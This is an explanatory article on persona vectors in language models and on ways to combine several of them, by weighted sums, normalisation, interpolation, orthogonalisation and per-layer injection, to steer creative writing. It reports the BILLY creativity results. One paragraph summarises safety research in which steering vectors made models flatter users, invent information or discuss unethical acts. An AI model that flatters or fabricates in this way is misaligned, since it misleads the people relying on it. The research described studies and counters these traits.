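# Composing persona vectors for creative generation in language models

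## What is a persona vector, and how does adding one change a model's writing?

A persona vector is a direction in a large language model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait, a role or a manner of writing. Researchers find it by taking the difference between the model's activations on text that shows the trait and on text that does not. When they add this vector to the activations while the model is writing, the output tends to take on the trait, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. This is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's output by altering its activations during generation and leaves its weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged.

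Early work on persona vectors came from safety research and focused on malice, flattery and the invention of facts. Stories usually need more than one quality, so someone with a vector for melancholy and another for humour may want to use both in the same generation. Using two or more separately extracted vectors together is called composition. Whether it works depends first on what a single vector contains and on how strongly a model can be steered before its prose becomes incoherent.

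### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. The model then runs again with the new token added to the end of the text.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters that is used in much of this research, has 28 of them. For each token, the model holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens within a layer. An attention block first adds information from other tokens, and then a small network that processes each token separately makes its own addition. Because layers add to the vector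 rather than replace it, the vector acts as a running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into probabilities for the next token.

Steering relies on the observation that many properties that people can name, such as sentiment or formality, seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space of numbers, so that moving the activations along a direction strengthens the property. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when they are opposite.

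### From a trait description to a vector

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey, describes the procedure that most later studies follow. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, also titled *Persona vectors* (2025), the only input is a trait and a description of it in ordinary language, and the rest is automatic. Izawa and colleagues reran the procedure and reported the quantities involved.

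The pipeline first turns the description into pairs of opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it not to. For humour, Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, paired an instruction to use jokes and puns with an instruction to be serious. The pipeline also needs questions that give the trait a chance to appear. Chen and colleagues used five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which makes 200 combinations for a trait, half of which tell the model to show it.

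The model then answers every question under both kinds of prompt. Some answers will ignore the instruction, so another language model, called the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a typical filter, which keeps a pair of answers only if the answer prompted to show the trait scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. Wu and Henriksson also discarded answers that scored under 50 for coherence.

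Next the researchers record the residual stream at every layer for each surviving answer. An answer of 200 tokens gives 200 vectors per layer, and they average these into one. The average covers the tokens of the answer and leaves out those of the prompt, which keeps the wording of the instruction itself from entering it directly. Subtraction finishes the job:

vector at a layer = mean activation over answers with the trait − mean activation over answers without it

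Both sets of answers respond to the same 20 questions, so subject matter and ordinary grammar largely cancel out. The remaining difference is the persona vector, with one candidate for each layer.

A vector for the same persona can also be trained. *SYNC* (2026) describes fitting it by preference optimisation, which updates only the vector and keeps the model's weights frozen. This requires a training run for each persona, whereas the plain difference of means involves no training.

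### Adding the vector during generation

To steer, a few lines of code intercept the residual stream at one chosen layer and change it before the next layer reads it:

new activation = old activation + coefficient × vector

The code makes the same addition at every token of the answer. A positive coefficient pushes the answer towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. The applied magnitude is the length of what the code adds, which is the coefficient times the vector's own length.

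The following example is invented, including its numbers and text. Suppose someone wants a sombre story and describes the trait as grave, subdued and attentive to loss. One system prompt asks for gravity in every answer, and an opposing prompt asks for a light, even tone. Asked about making coffee, the model under the first prompt writes about a widower who still sets out two cups, and the judge scores the answer 84. Under the second prompt, the model gives brewing times, and the answer scores 6. Both answers are kept. Another answer under the sombre prompt also lists brewing times, scores 30 and is discarded.

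Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of thousands. The mean over the sombre answers is (2.0, -1.0, 0.5) and the mean over the other answers is (0.5, -0.5, 0.5), so the sombre vector is the difference, (1.5, -0.5, 0). The user's prompt asks for the opening of a story about a lighthouse keeper who sights a boat, and doesn't mention mood. When the model has written "The boat came in", the stream at the chosen layer is (1.0, 3.0, -2.0). With a coefficient of 2, the code adds (3.0, -1.0, 0), and the later layers run as usual on the result, (4.0, 2.0, -2.0). The probability of "empty" as the next word rises from 2 to 11 per cent, and the sampling step happens to pick it.

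The effect then compounds, because each new token depends on the text so far as well as on the vector. Once the model has written that the boat is empty, it is likely to go on to the missing crew even without steering.

### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

Chen and colleagues tried every fourth layer. Izawa and colleagues report that Chen's group chose layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for every trait except hallucination, which worked best at layer 16, and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B for all traits. Other searches gave similar results. When *PERSONA* (2026) compared five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a coefficient of 1.0, layer 20 had the highest average trait score, 71.4, and was best for eight of ten personality vectors. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that layer 15 worked best in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 in the much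 deeper Llama 3 70B. Izawa and colleagues offer a partial explanation: in Qwen2.5-7B, the persona direction in the residual stream changes sharply at the attention block of layer 20 and then stays steady through the final layer. Adding the vector earlier would act on a direction that the model has not finished forming.

Coefficients transfer between models much less well. Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, adopted a coefficient of 2.0 from Chen and colleagues, and found that results on three small models were stable between 1.0 and 2.5 and worse at 0.1 and at 5. Yet *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists a coefficient of 0.3 for a humour vector in OLMo-3-7B, also at layer 20, and 0.15 for an impoliteness vector in Apertus-8B, both chosen to preserve coherence. These values don't conflict, because a coefficient's effect depends on the length of the vector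 it multiplies and the size of the activations that vector is added to, and both differ between models. Comparisons between studies should therefore use applied magnitudes, especially when several vectors are added together.

Researchers tune the layer and coefficient for each vector. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20. Among the combinations whose coherence averaged at least 75, they kept the one with the strongest trait, then searched nearby coefficients in steps of 0.1. They scored each combination in the first, coarse search on five questions, which is little evidence for a choice that all the later results depend on, though a finer search would take more compute.

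### Trait expression against coherence

Two scores are common in this literature. Trait expression is a judge model's rating, usually from 0 to 100, of how strongly a text shows the trait. Coherence is a score for whether the text is fluent and makes sense, and papers measure it in different ways. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score clarity and the absence of confusion and fabrication. Others use perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, but a story can have high perplexity because it is incoherent or because it is original.

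Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Anthropic reports that adding the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. These trials show that the vectors cause the behaviour, which a correlation between activations and behaviour could not establish. The team also trained models on data that gave them bad traits, then subtracted the corresponding vectors during generation. This weakened the traits but could also lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Because that experiment removed traits from models trained to have them, the replications are more informative about adding a trait to an ordinary model.

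Izawa and colleagues steered the same two models in both directions with six personas, including humour. Coherence fell either way, but earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. MMLU scores stayed within 0.5 per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the prose incoherent. A multiple-choice question needs only one short answer, whereas a story is hundreds of tokens long and early errors carry into later text. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a steered model can still write.

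In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, the fullest study of rising coefficients, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait expression rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence only fell. Trait expression presumably declined because a judge can find little personality in incoherent text. Averaged over all trials, steered text scored 49.3 for coherence against about 88 for prompted text. That average seems to include coefficients nobody would choose, so it overstates how much careful steering harms coherence.

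A fairer measure is how strongly a vector can express a trait while the text stays readable. With mean coherence held at 75 or above, the best trait expression scores for plain difference-of-means vectors in *Persona Dosing* (2026) were 41.9 on a Llama model, 64.0 on a Qwen model and 68.2 on a Gemma model. These scores are averages over three traits, each at its own best setting. The paper proposes a rival method, which scores between 75.1 and 86.0, and papers that propose a new method don't always tune their baselines as carefully. Still, the results suggest that a single vector often leaves a trait well short of full strength, even when no other vector is reducing coherence.

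Damage to content is harder to see in these scores. Wu and Henriksson steered three models with seven traits while the models wrote short answers to school examination questions. On the small Qwen3-4B, the humour vector lowered answer quality by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the failures included fabricated evidence, internal contradictions and leaked planning text. Steering in the opposite direction often lowered quality too, which would be unexpected if the vectors changed only style. The losses on Qwen3-4B were 3.7 times larger for questions in English language arts, such as literary analysis, than for science questions. Qwen3-32B showed no significant loss, but all three models received the same coefficient of 2.0, so the steering may have been weaker relative to that model's activations. The study tested exam answers rather than stories, but fiction is also open-ended, and the effects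 were largest on open-ended questions.

### Traits, roles and styles

Researchers apply the name "persona vector" to three rather different things, and the difference lies mostly in the text they subtract.

A trait vector, such as one for humour, usually contrasts the trait with its opposite. Pai and colleagues wanted vectors for professional roles, including an environmentalist and a creative professional. Because an environmentalist has no useful opposite, they instead contrasted answers given in the role with answers given under the neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant. The resulting vector will capture whatever separates a specialist's answer from a generic one, including subject matter as well as attitude.

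For styles, the text can come from people. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, ran a 14-billion-parameter model over 100 passages from Steven Spielberg's films and 100 from Martin Scorsese's. The model only processed the passages and answered no questions. They then subtracted the mean activation for 100 neutral narrative passages from the mean for each director. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, built a vector for an individual writer's style. They had a language model write a generic text from the same input as a text the person had written, then took the difference between the activations for the two. Because the two texts share a topic, the subtraction should remove more of the content than it does when film scenes are compared with unrelated narrative.

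It is still unclear which kind of persona steers best. Bas and Novak found that personality traits scored 90.8 with steering, slightly above the 87.9 the same model scored with a prompt. Archetypes such as a pirate scored 67.1 with steering and 88.7 with a prompt, and public figures such as Marie Curie scored 51.4 and 89.1. They argue that a vector can shift a disposition but cannot supply biographical knowledge. That is plausible, but when they varied the steering coefficient, archetypes and formatting habits had the highest peak scores, above personality traits. Only public figures did badly in both comparisons.

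Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 writing preferences on two models. Steering worked well on both models for formal tone, rhetorical questions and step-by-step structure, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the worst. Adding the same vector at every token suits a quality that runs through the whole text better than it suits rhyme, which matters at the ends of lines.

### Why a single vector is an approximation

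A persona vector contains every average difference between the two sets of text, including those the researcher didn't intend and the label doesn't mention. If the sombre answers in the invented example also had longer sentences and mentioned rain more often, the lighthouse story will too. Sahoo and Shenk chose Spielberg and Scorsese as moral opposites, but found a cosine similarity of about 0.29 between their vectors, which they attribute to the directors' shared cinematic emotional content. Part of the similarity may instead arise because both vectors subtract the same neutral mean.

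Averaging over more contrasting pairs reduces the influence of accidental differences. Hao and colleagues measured MMLU while steering at a strength of 2 with vectors made from varying numbers of pairs. With a single pair, scores fell by 30.7 per cent on Llama 3 8B and by 60.0 per cent on Llama 3 70B. With 89 pairs, the smaller model scored slightly above its baseline and the larger one 8.4 per cent below. However, averaging does not remove systematic differences, such as every sombre answer mentioning a death.

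A vector's effect also depends on the setting it came from. When Subbiah and colleagues moved vectors from general questions to summaries and emails, many traits weakened, though tweet style grew stronger. Hao and colleagues found that vectors that had worked on held-out items of the original test had no obvious effect on realistic user questions. They extracted those vectors from the letters A and B in multiple-choice answers, a much narrower source than whole responses, so their result is probably close to the worst case. Still, a humour vector extracted from questions about exercise and public speaking may not work as well on a short story, which is a very different kind of writing.

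More than one vector can produce the same steering effect, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a vector *v* with a small coefficient α changes the model's output scores by approximately α*Jv*, where *J* is the matrix that translates small changes in activations into changes in output. If some direction *n* has no effect on the output, so that *Jn* = 0, then *J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv*. Under this approximation, *v* + *n* has the same effect as *v* even though it points in a different direction. The same is true for any multiple of *n*, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. The argument requires such directions to exist, and because *J* changes with the text, a direction that has no effect at one token may have an effect at the next.

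They tested five traits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but the results support the claim less firmly than they suggest. Adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector barely changed the output, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But each added direction had a length of one, so it would hardly have altered a much longer steering vector. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which picks the direction of greatest variation. The cosine similarities between the two kinds of vector ranged from -0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the output were nearly equal. It would be striking if two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions moved the sentiment equally, but the effects would also be nearly equal if neither vector did much.

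A weaker form of the theoretical point holds despite these doubts. If either of two persona vectors has substitutes that steer equally well, the angle between the two vectors partly reflects how they were extracted. This matters to anyone using the angle to predict whether the personas will combine.

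## How can several persona vectors be combined into one intervention?

Steering with two persona vectors takes little more code than steering with one. If both belong to the same layer, the code adds them and injects the sum, called the composite vector, at every token. Researchers must first decide how to scale or alter each vector and whether to use the same layer for all of them. These choices determine how far the activations move towards each trait.

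A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the differences. Suppose a writer wants a story that is both suspenseful and lyrical, and the suspense vector is *v*₁ = (10, 0) and the lyricism vector is *v*₂ = (1.2, 3.8). A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 10 for suspense and about 3.98 for lyricism. Their cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, 12 / (10 × 3.98), or about 0.30, so they overlap a little.

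The cosine between a composite and *v*₁ measures only how closely the composite points towards suspense. The projection of the composite on a trait's direction measures how far it moves the activations towards that trait, and is the dot product of the composite with the trait's vector scaled to length 1. The suspense vector has a projection of 10 on its own direction and 3.0 on the lyricism direction, so steering for suspense alone also moves the activations slightly towards lyrical prose.

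### Weighted sums and plain means

The simplest method multiplies each vector by its own coefficient and adds the results:

composite = α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₙ*v*ₙ

Persona vectors can be combined by multiplying each one by a coefficient and adding the results, in any order. The extracted vectors stay unchanged, and the user tunes one coefficient per trait. In *PERSONA*, the coefficients run from -2 to 2, with negative values suppressing a trait, and the code ignores any trait whose coefficient is from -0.5 to 0.5. Using the same coefficient for every vector requires less tuning. For a baseline, *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) multiplied every vector by 3.0, a value chosen by steering one behaviour at a time.

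With both coefficients at 1, the composite vector in the example is (11.2, 3.8). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the suspense vector and 0.59 with the lyricism vector. The composite points closer to suspense because the suspense vector is longer, even though the user weighted both traits equally.

The sum has a projection of 7.0 on the lyricism direction, more than the 3.98 of the lyricism vector alone, because the suspense vector contributes 3.0. The problem is that a model can be pushed only so far before its prose becomes incoherent. Suppose that limit is an applied magnitude of 8. Used alone, the lyricism vector could have a coefficient of 2, which brings it almost exactly to the limit. The sum has a length of 11.8, so the user must shrink it by about a third. The lyricism vector then contributes a length of only 2.7, against 6.8 from the suspense vector.

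Real vectors can differ in length by similar amounts. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared trait vectors in Llama-3.2-3B and found that the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, close to the ratio of 2.5 in the example. The ratio fell to 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. Which trait had the longest vector also changed with depth, so moving a sum to another layer can change which trait prevails.

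Pai and colleagues use a plain mean with a single coefficient:

composite = α × (*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ) / *n*

In the example, the mean is (5.6, 1.9), which points in the same direction as the sum, so averaging does not correct for the difference in length between the vectors. Averaging keeps the weights equal and leaves only α to tune, but each added persona reduces the weight of the others. With the coefficient of 2.0 that Pai and colleagues chose, each persona has an effective coefficient of 1.0 when two are averaged and 0.29 when seven are.

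Subbiah and colleagues also tested a "tuned mean", in which they multiplied each vector by the coefficient that had worked best for it alone and then averaged the results. This preserves the vectors' relative strengths from single-trait tests but requires a coefficient search for every trait. With two traits, averaging still halves each vector's tuned strength.

### Scaling the vectors to equal length

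To stop the longer vector from prevailing, one can divide each vector by its own length before averaging. If *u* = *v* / |*v*|, then

composite = α × (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

The unit-length vectors in the example are (1, 0) and (0.30, 0.95), and their mean is (0.65, 0.48). The mean has a cosine of 0.81 with each vector, so it is equally aligned with both traits. Its length is also 0.81, compared with 1 for each original vector.

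The user tunes only α, but α must now replace the length that scaling removed, and the right value varies greatly between models. Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of the vectors at each layer, which gave 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, but only 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The average vector must therefore have been about seven times as long in the Qwen model, and in both models its length roughly doubled over four layers. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) scaled every vector to unit length so that the coefficient alone would set the applied magnitude. They also searched much larger values on two Qwen models (10 to 80) than on two Llama models (1 to 8).

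In the example, setting α to twice the average vector length gives α = 14 and a composite of (9.1, 6.7). Suspense and lyricism each contribute a length of 7, whereas in the plain sum they contributed 10 and 3.98.

But equal length may not be the right target. A persona vector's original length is the distance between the average activations for answers with the trait and for answers without it. If lyrical prose involves only a small change in the activations, a length of 7 pushes the model nearly twice as far as the lyrical answers went. But the vector may be short because the contrasting answers weren't very different, in which case stretching it makes sense. We can't tell from the length alone which explanation is correct.

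Weighting each vector by the other's length is another way to equalise them. A method for checking facts across languages, *ORBIT* (2026), which shares only its name with the work by Ghasemi and colleagues, sets the two coefficients as

α₁ = λ|*v*₂| / (|*v*₁| + |*v*₂|) and α₂ = λ|*v*₁| / (|*v*₁| + |*v*₂|)

where λ is the overall strength. With λ at 1, suspense gets a coefficient of 0.285 and lyricism 0.715, and both contribute a length of 2.85. The proportions are the same as after scaling to unit length. In the fact-checking method, one vector acts on the tokens of a claim and the other on the tokens of the evidence, so the code never adds both to the same activation. A story would need both at every token.

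Even when the vectors have equal length, their coefficients depend on one another because, as Ghasemi and colleagues point out, each vector contributes to the other's projection unless their cosine is zero. With coefficients α₁ and α₂ on the unit vectors for suspense and lyricism, the projection on suspense is α₁ + 0.30α₂ and the projection on lyricism is 0.30α₁ + α₂. Ghasemi and colleagues call the resulting calibration a combinatorial problem, which seems too strong for this part of it, since anyone who knows which projections they want can solve the two equations. For a projection of 1 on both traits, both coefficients should be 0.77. Ghasemi and colleagues also raise the harder problem that nobody knows in advance how far to push each trait.

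### Interpolating between two vectors

Interpolation lets a user move gradually from one trait to another. Sahoo and Shenk mix two unit-length vectors according to a number *t* between 0 and 1:

composite = λ × [(1 − *t*)*u*₁ + *t* *u*₂]

The two weights add up to 1. The user tunes the mix *t* and the coefficient λ, and Sahoo and Shenk tried five mixes and four coefficients. A mix of 0.5 gives the mean of the unit vectors, which has a cosine of 0.81 with each trait's vector. A mix of 0.25, which is three parts suspense to one part lyricism, has a cosine of 0.96 with suspense and 0.55 with lyricism.

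Changing the mix also changes the strength of the steering. In the example, the vector before multiplication by λ has a length of 1 at a mix of 0 or 1, 0.86 at 0.25 and 0.81 at 0.5. Sahoo and Shenk prove that the even mix always gives the shortest vector, unless the two vectors point the same way. Comparing mixes at a fixed λ therefore also means comparing different steering strengths. Rescaling every mix to length 1 before multiplying by λ would separate the two effects.

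### Removing the overlap before adding

Orthogonalisation deals with the angle between the vectors. It keeps one vector whole and subtracts from the other the part that points along the first:

new *v*₂ = *v*₂ − (*v*₂ · *u*₁)*u*₁

In the example, the dot product of the lyricism vector with (1, 0) is 1.2, so subtracting (1.2, 0) leaves (0, 3.8). Adding this to the suspense vector gives (10, 3.8), which has a projection of 10 on suspense, the same as the suspense vector alone. The lyricism vector loses only about 5 per cent of its length because the overlap was small. At a cosine of 0.8 it would lose 40 per cent.

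Reversing the order produces a different intervention. If the lyricism vector stays whole, the subtraction turns the suspense vector into (9.1, -2.9), and the sum becomes (10.3, 0.9). The projection on lyricism is 3.98, exactly what it would be if the user had steered for lyricism alone. The composite's cosine with lyricism is 0.39, compared with 0.62 in the first order. Keeping the lyricism vector whole makes the composite less lyrical because the original suspense vector also pushed towards lyricism, and the subtraction removes that push.

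Orthogonalisation is more clearly useful when two vectors conflict. If the lyricism vector were (-1.2, 3.8), the plain sum would have a projection of 8.8 on suspense, and removing the overlap from the lyricism vector would restore the full 10. When vectors overlap, orthogonalisation makes them independent but reduces the push towards one trait.

With three or more vectors, the usual procedure removes from each vector whatever it shares with all the earlier ones, so later vectors tend to lose more. The user must choose this order and a coefficient for each trait. Subbiah and colleagues took the coefficients from single-trait tests and kept them after the subtraction, so the second trait was applied at a smaller magnitude than they had tuned. Ghasemi and colleagues found that order mattered in a similar way when they rotated the activations towards one trait after another.

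### Injecting each vector at its own layer

Instead of building one composite, the code can inject each vector at the layer where it works best alone. Kang and colleagues express this as

new activation at layer *l*ᵢ = old activation at layer *l*ᵢ + αᵢ*u*ᵢ

for each trait *i*, and add the scaled vectors together if two traits share a layer. The method leaves every vector's direction and strength unchanged, and the user has to tune a layer and a coefficient for each trait. Kang and colleagues tried four layers and five strengths, which makes 20 settings for one trait. Searching the settings of two traits jointly would take 400 trials, so they reused the best settings from the single-trait tests. When they combined an output language with conciseness, for example, they could inject the language vector at an earlier layer, where it had worked better.

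Suppose the user adds the suspense vector at layer 16 and the lyricism vector at layer 20. The residual stream carries the suspense vector forward, and the layers in between add their own responses to it. The lyricism vector therefore enters a different stream from the one on which the user tuned its coefficient. Without those responses, the total after the second injection would be the plain sum again, (11.2, 3.8), and suspense would still dominate. Both vectors are also added at full strength, so if the user tuned each one close to the point where the text becomes incoherent, the two together may pass it.

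Published comparisons don't always test these methods separately. Subbiah and colleagues orthogonalised or averaged two vectors only when both traits had the same best layer. For other pairs, both methods applied the vectors at separate layers, so three of the methods in their comparison became the same intervention. When the best layers did coincide, their separate-layers method shifted the second vector by one layer without changing its coefficient.

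Comparisons of steering strength also have to account for the number of layers steered. Sahoo and Shenk inject their mix at all 19 layers from 20 to 38. The injections accumulate in the residual stream, so their coefficient of 1 steers much more strongly than the same coefficient at a single layer.

### How adding traits dilutes each one

In the example, the mean of the two unit vectors has a projection of 0.65 on each trait, compared with 1 for that trait's own unit vector. The projection shrinks further as more traits are averaged.

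Let *m* be the mean of *n* unit vectors, and suppose that every pair has the same cosine *r*. The squared length of *m* is its dot product with itself, which is the sum of *n*² dot products divided by *n*². In *n* of these, a unit vector meets itself and the result is 1. In the other *n*(*n* − 1), it meets a different vector and the result is *r*. Therefore

|*m*|² = [*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*² = [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

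The projection of *m* on any one member is the average of *n* dot products, of which one is 1 and the rest are *r*. This average is [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*, which is also the squared length of *m*. The cosine between *m* and each member is the projection divided by the length, so it equals the length. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.30 between them, the projection is 0.65, and the length of *m* and its cosine with each member are both 0.81, as found above.

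The table shows how much of each trait remains if the coefficient stays the same, and what it would take to restore full strength. All figures are relative to a single unit-length vector.

| Number of traits | Cosine between traits | Projection on each trait | Coefficient needed to restore it | Total length after restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
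| 4 | -0.2 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

When four unrelated traits are combined, each keeps a quarter of the strength it has alone. Similar traits lose less because they reinforce one another, while conflicting traits can cancel almost completely.

Part of the loss comes from averaging. The mean of four unrelated unit vectors has a length of 0.5, so with the same coefficient, the user injects only half as much as with a single vector. Doubling the coefficient brings the composite back to length 1, the same as when steering for one trait, and raises each trait to half its single-vector strength. Restoring all four traits to full strength requires injecting twice the length of a single vector, which may make the output less coherent.

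*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reports author-style vectors that were 18 to 36 per cent as long as the activations they modified. Four unrelated vectors of that size, added at full strength, would have a combined length of 36 to 72 per cent of the activations' length. The paper also notes that unrelated vectors in its 2,560-dimensional model should have cosines near zero, so the rows for unrelated traits are not an extreme case.

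The rule also helps explain a result from Subbiah and colleagues. They held α fixed while combining up to four traits by the unit-length mean, and found that coherence rose as trait expression fell. They suggest that users may need to raise α whenever they add a trait. A coefficient tuned for two traits is likely to be too low for four.

When the cosines differ between pairs, the mean of several unit vectors has a larger projection onto the traits that are more similar to the rest. For example, if two of three vectors have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and are orthogonal to the third, the mean's projection is 0.53 onto each of the two similar vectors and 0.33 onto the third. A writer who combines dread and melancholy with an unrelated vector for humour may therefore get less humour than the equal weights suggest.

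### From the added vector to the text

These calculations describe the activations at the moment of injection. For very small additions, the effects on the output also add up, because *J*(*a* + *b*) = *Ja* + *Jb* in the approximation used earlier for a single vector. But the later layers don't respond linearly to a vector a fifth or a third as long as the activations. Before each attention block and each small network, the model rescales the residual stream to a roughly standard length. A large addition therefore reduces the share of everything else in the stream, including the other trait and information about the story so far.

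This means that two vectors can have a joint effect that neither has alone:

interaction = effect of both − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

Each effect here is a change in some score relative to unsteered text. Researchers can't calculate the interaction between two vectors from their lengths and the angle between them. To measure it, they have to generate text without steering, with each vector separately, and with both together, then compare the scores.

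Vectors combined in equal proportions may affect the text unequally, because traits can respond differently to the same coefficient even when each vector is applied alone. In *PERSONA*, raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 to 2 raised the judge's score for carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8 to 96.2, and the score for nervousness from 13.0 to 45.6 to 96.8. On these figures, halving both coefficients from 2 to 1 would preserve most of the carelessness but lose more than half of the nervousness. Compounding during generation can then widen the gap. When Sahoo and Shenk gave their two directors equal weight, a classifier assigned nearly all the resulting text to Spielberg.

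Pai and colleagues averaged the vectors for a creative professional and an environmentalist in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As expected from averaging, the blend moved the activations less far in the creative direction than the creative vector did alone, but the model's answers to creativity tasks scored higher for originality with the blend.

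## Does a blend of personas produce more creative answers than a prompt?

The blend that raised originality on Llama is an example of BILLY, a method that Pai and colleagues designed to replace a discussion among several copies of a model while using less compute. In such a discussion, each copy plays a role, reads the others' answers and revises its own over several rounds. BILLY averages the vectors for the roles and adds the result to one model, which answers once. Pai and colleagues presented it in March 2026 at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics.

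On two of the three models tested, the blend scored well above every prompt for originality. It is much less certain that combining personas produced the gain, because one of the blended vectors was already a creativity vector.

### The tasks and the rival methods

BILLY's default blend averages the vectors for a creative professional, an environmentalist and a futurist, with the futurist counted twice, matching the two futurists in the discussion. The futurist therefore gets half the weight and the creative professional only a quarter. The code adds this average at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.0 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it.

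The tasks are based on creativity tests that the psychologists Wallach and Kogan published in 1965, and GPT-4 wrote additional items. In "alternative uses", the model lists unusual uses for an object such as a mug. In "instances", it lists examples of a category, such as square things. In "similarities", it lists ways that two things, such as a brick and a stone, are alike. In "scientific", it lists ideas such as scientific uses for a spoon. The model gives five answers for each item.

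GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on two measures from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which psychologists use on people. Originality is how rare and unexpected the ideas are, and elaboration is how much detail they contain. Pai and colleagues left out the Torrance measures for the number and variety of ideas because a model can produce as many ideas as it is asked for.

The simplest baseline is a prompt that asks for innovative and original answers. A second version raises the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, so the model chooses unlikely words more often. The multi-role prompt describes the environmentalist, the creative professional and the futurist, and tells the model to answer from all three perspectives. In the discussion, four copies of the model exchange answers for five rounds.

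### Originality rose on two models, elaboration less reliably

The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average scores for Qwen and Llama, with originality first and elaboration second.

| Model | Task | Plain prompt | Multi-role prompt | Discussion | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alternative uses | 4.03 / 4.84 | 4.07 / 4.91 | 4.24 / 4.88 | 4.71 / 4.86 |
| Qwen | Instances | 3.35 / 3.96 | 3.47 / 4.54 | 3.29 / 4.55 | 4.57 / 4.41 |
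| Qwen | Similarities | 2.50 / 4.68 | 3.08 / 4.81 | 3.19 / 4.84 | 4.36 / 4.66 |
| Qwen | Scientific | 3.63 / 4.67 | 3.65 / 4.54 | 3.45 / 4.64 | 4.48 / 4.32 |
| Llama | Alternative uses | 3.73 / 4.69 | 4.05 / 4.70 | 4.21 / 4.85 | 4.38 / 4.84 |
| Llama | Instances | 2.57 / 3.63 | 3.10 / 4.35 | 3.46 / 4.08 | 4.53 / 4.78 |
| Llama | Similarities | 3.12 / 4.73 | 3.01 / 4.63 | 2.91 / 4.37 | 4.39 / 4.68 |
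| Llama | Scientific | 3.65 / 4.63 | 3.54 / 4.58 | 3.24 / 4.26 | 4.48 / 4.51 |

The blend had the highest originality in every row. For Qwen on instances, the blend scored 4.57 and the multi-role prompt scored 3.47. Even counting the high-temperature prompt, the blend beat the best prompt by at least 0.33 points on these two models, and usually by much more.

On Qwen, however, the blend scored lower on elaboration than the multi-role prompt in all four tasks. In the scientific task, it also scored 0.35 below the plain prompt, so the ideas became more unusual but less developed.

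The results for Gemma are not very informative, because the plain prompt already scored between 4.79 and 4.97 for originality. The blend scored between 4.94 and 4.99, slightly higher on two tasks and slightly lower on the other two. Oddly, Gemma is the smallest of the three models, yet it got nearly full marks without any steering. This suggests that the judge gives top scores to answers that could still be much more creative.

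Pai and colleagues report that 74 per cent of all their comparisons favoured the blend at the 5 per cent significance level, mostly on originality. But some of the baselines were easy to beat. The discussion baseline scored lower than the plain prompt on the scientific task for both Qwen and Llama. The reason, as a published log shows, is that by the second round the environmentalist was repeating its first answer almost word for word, even though it had seen everyone else's.

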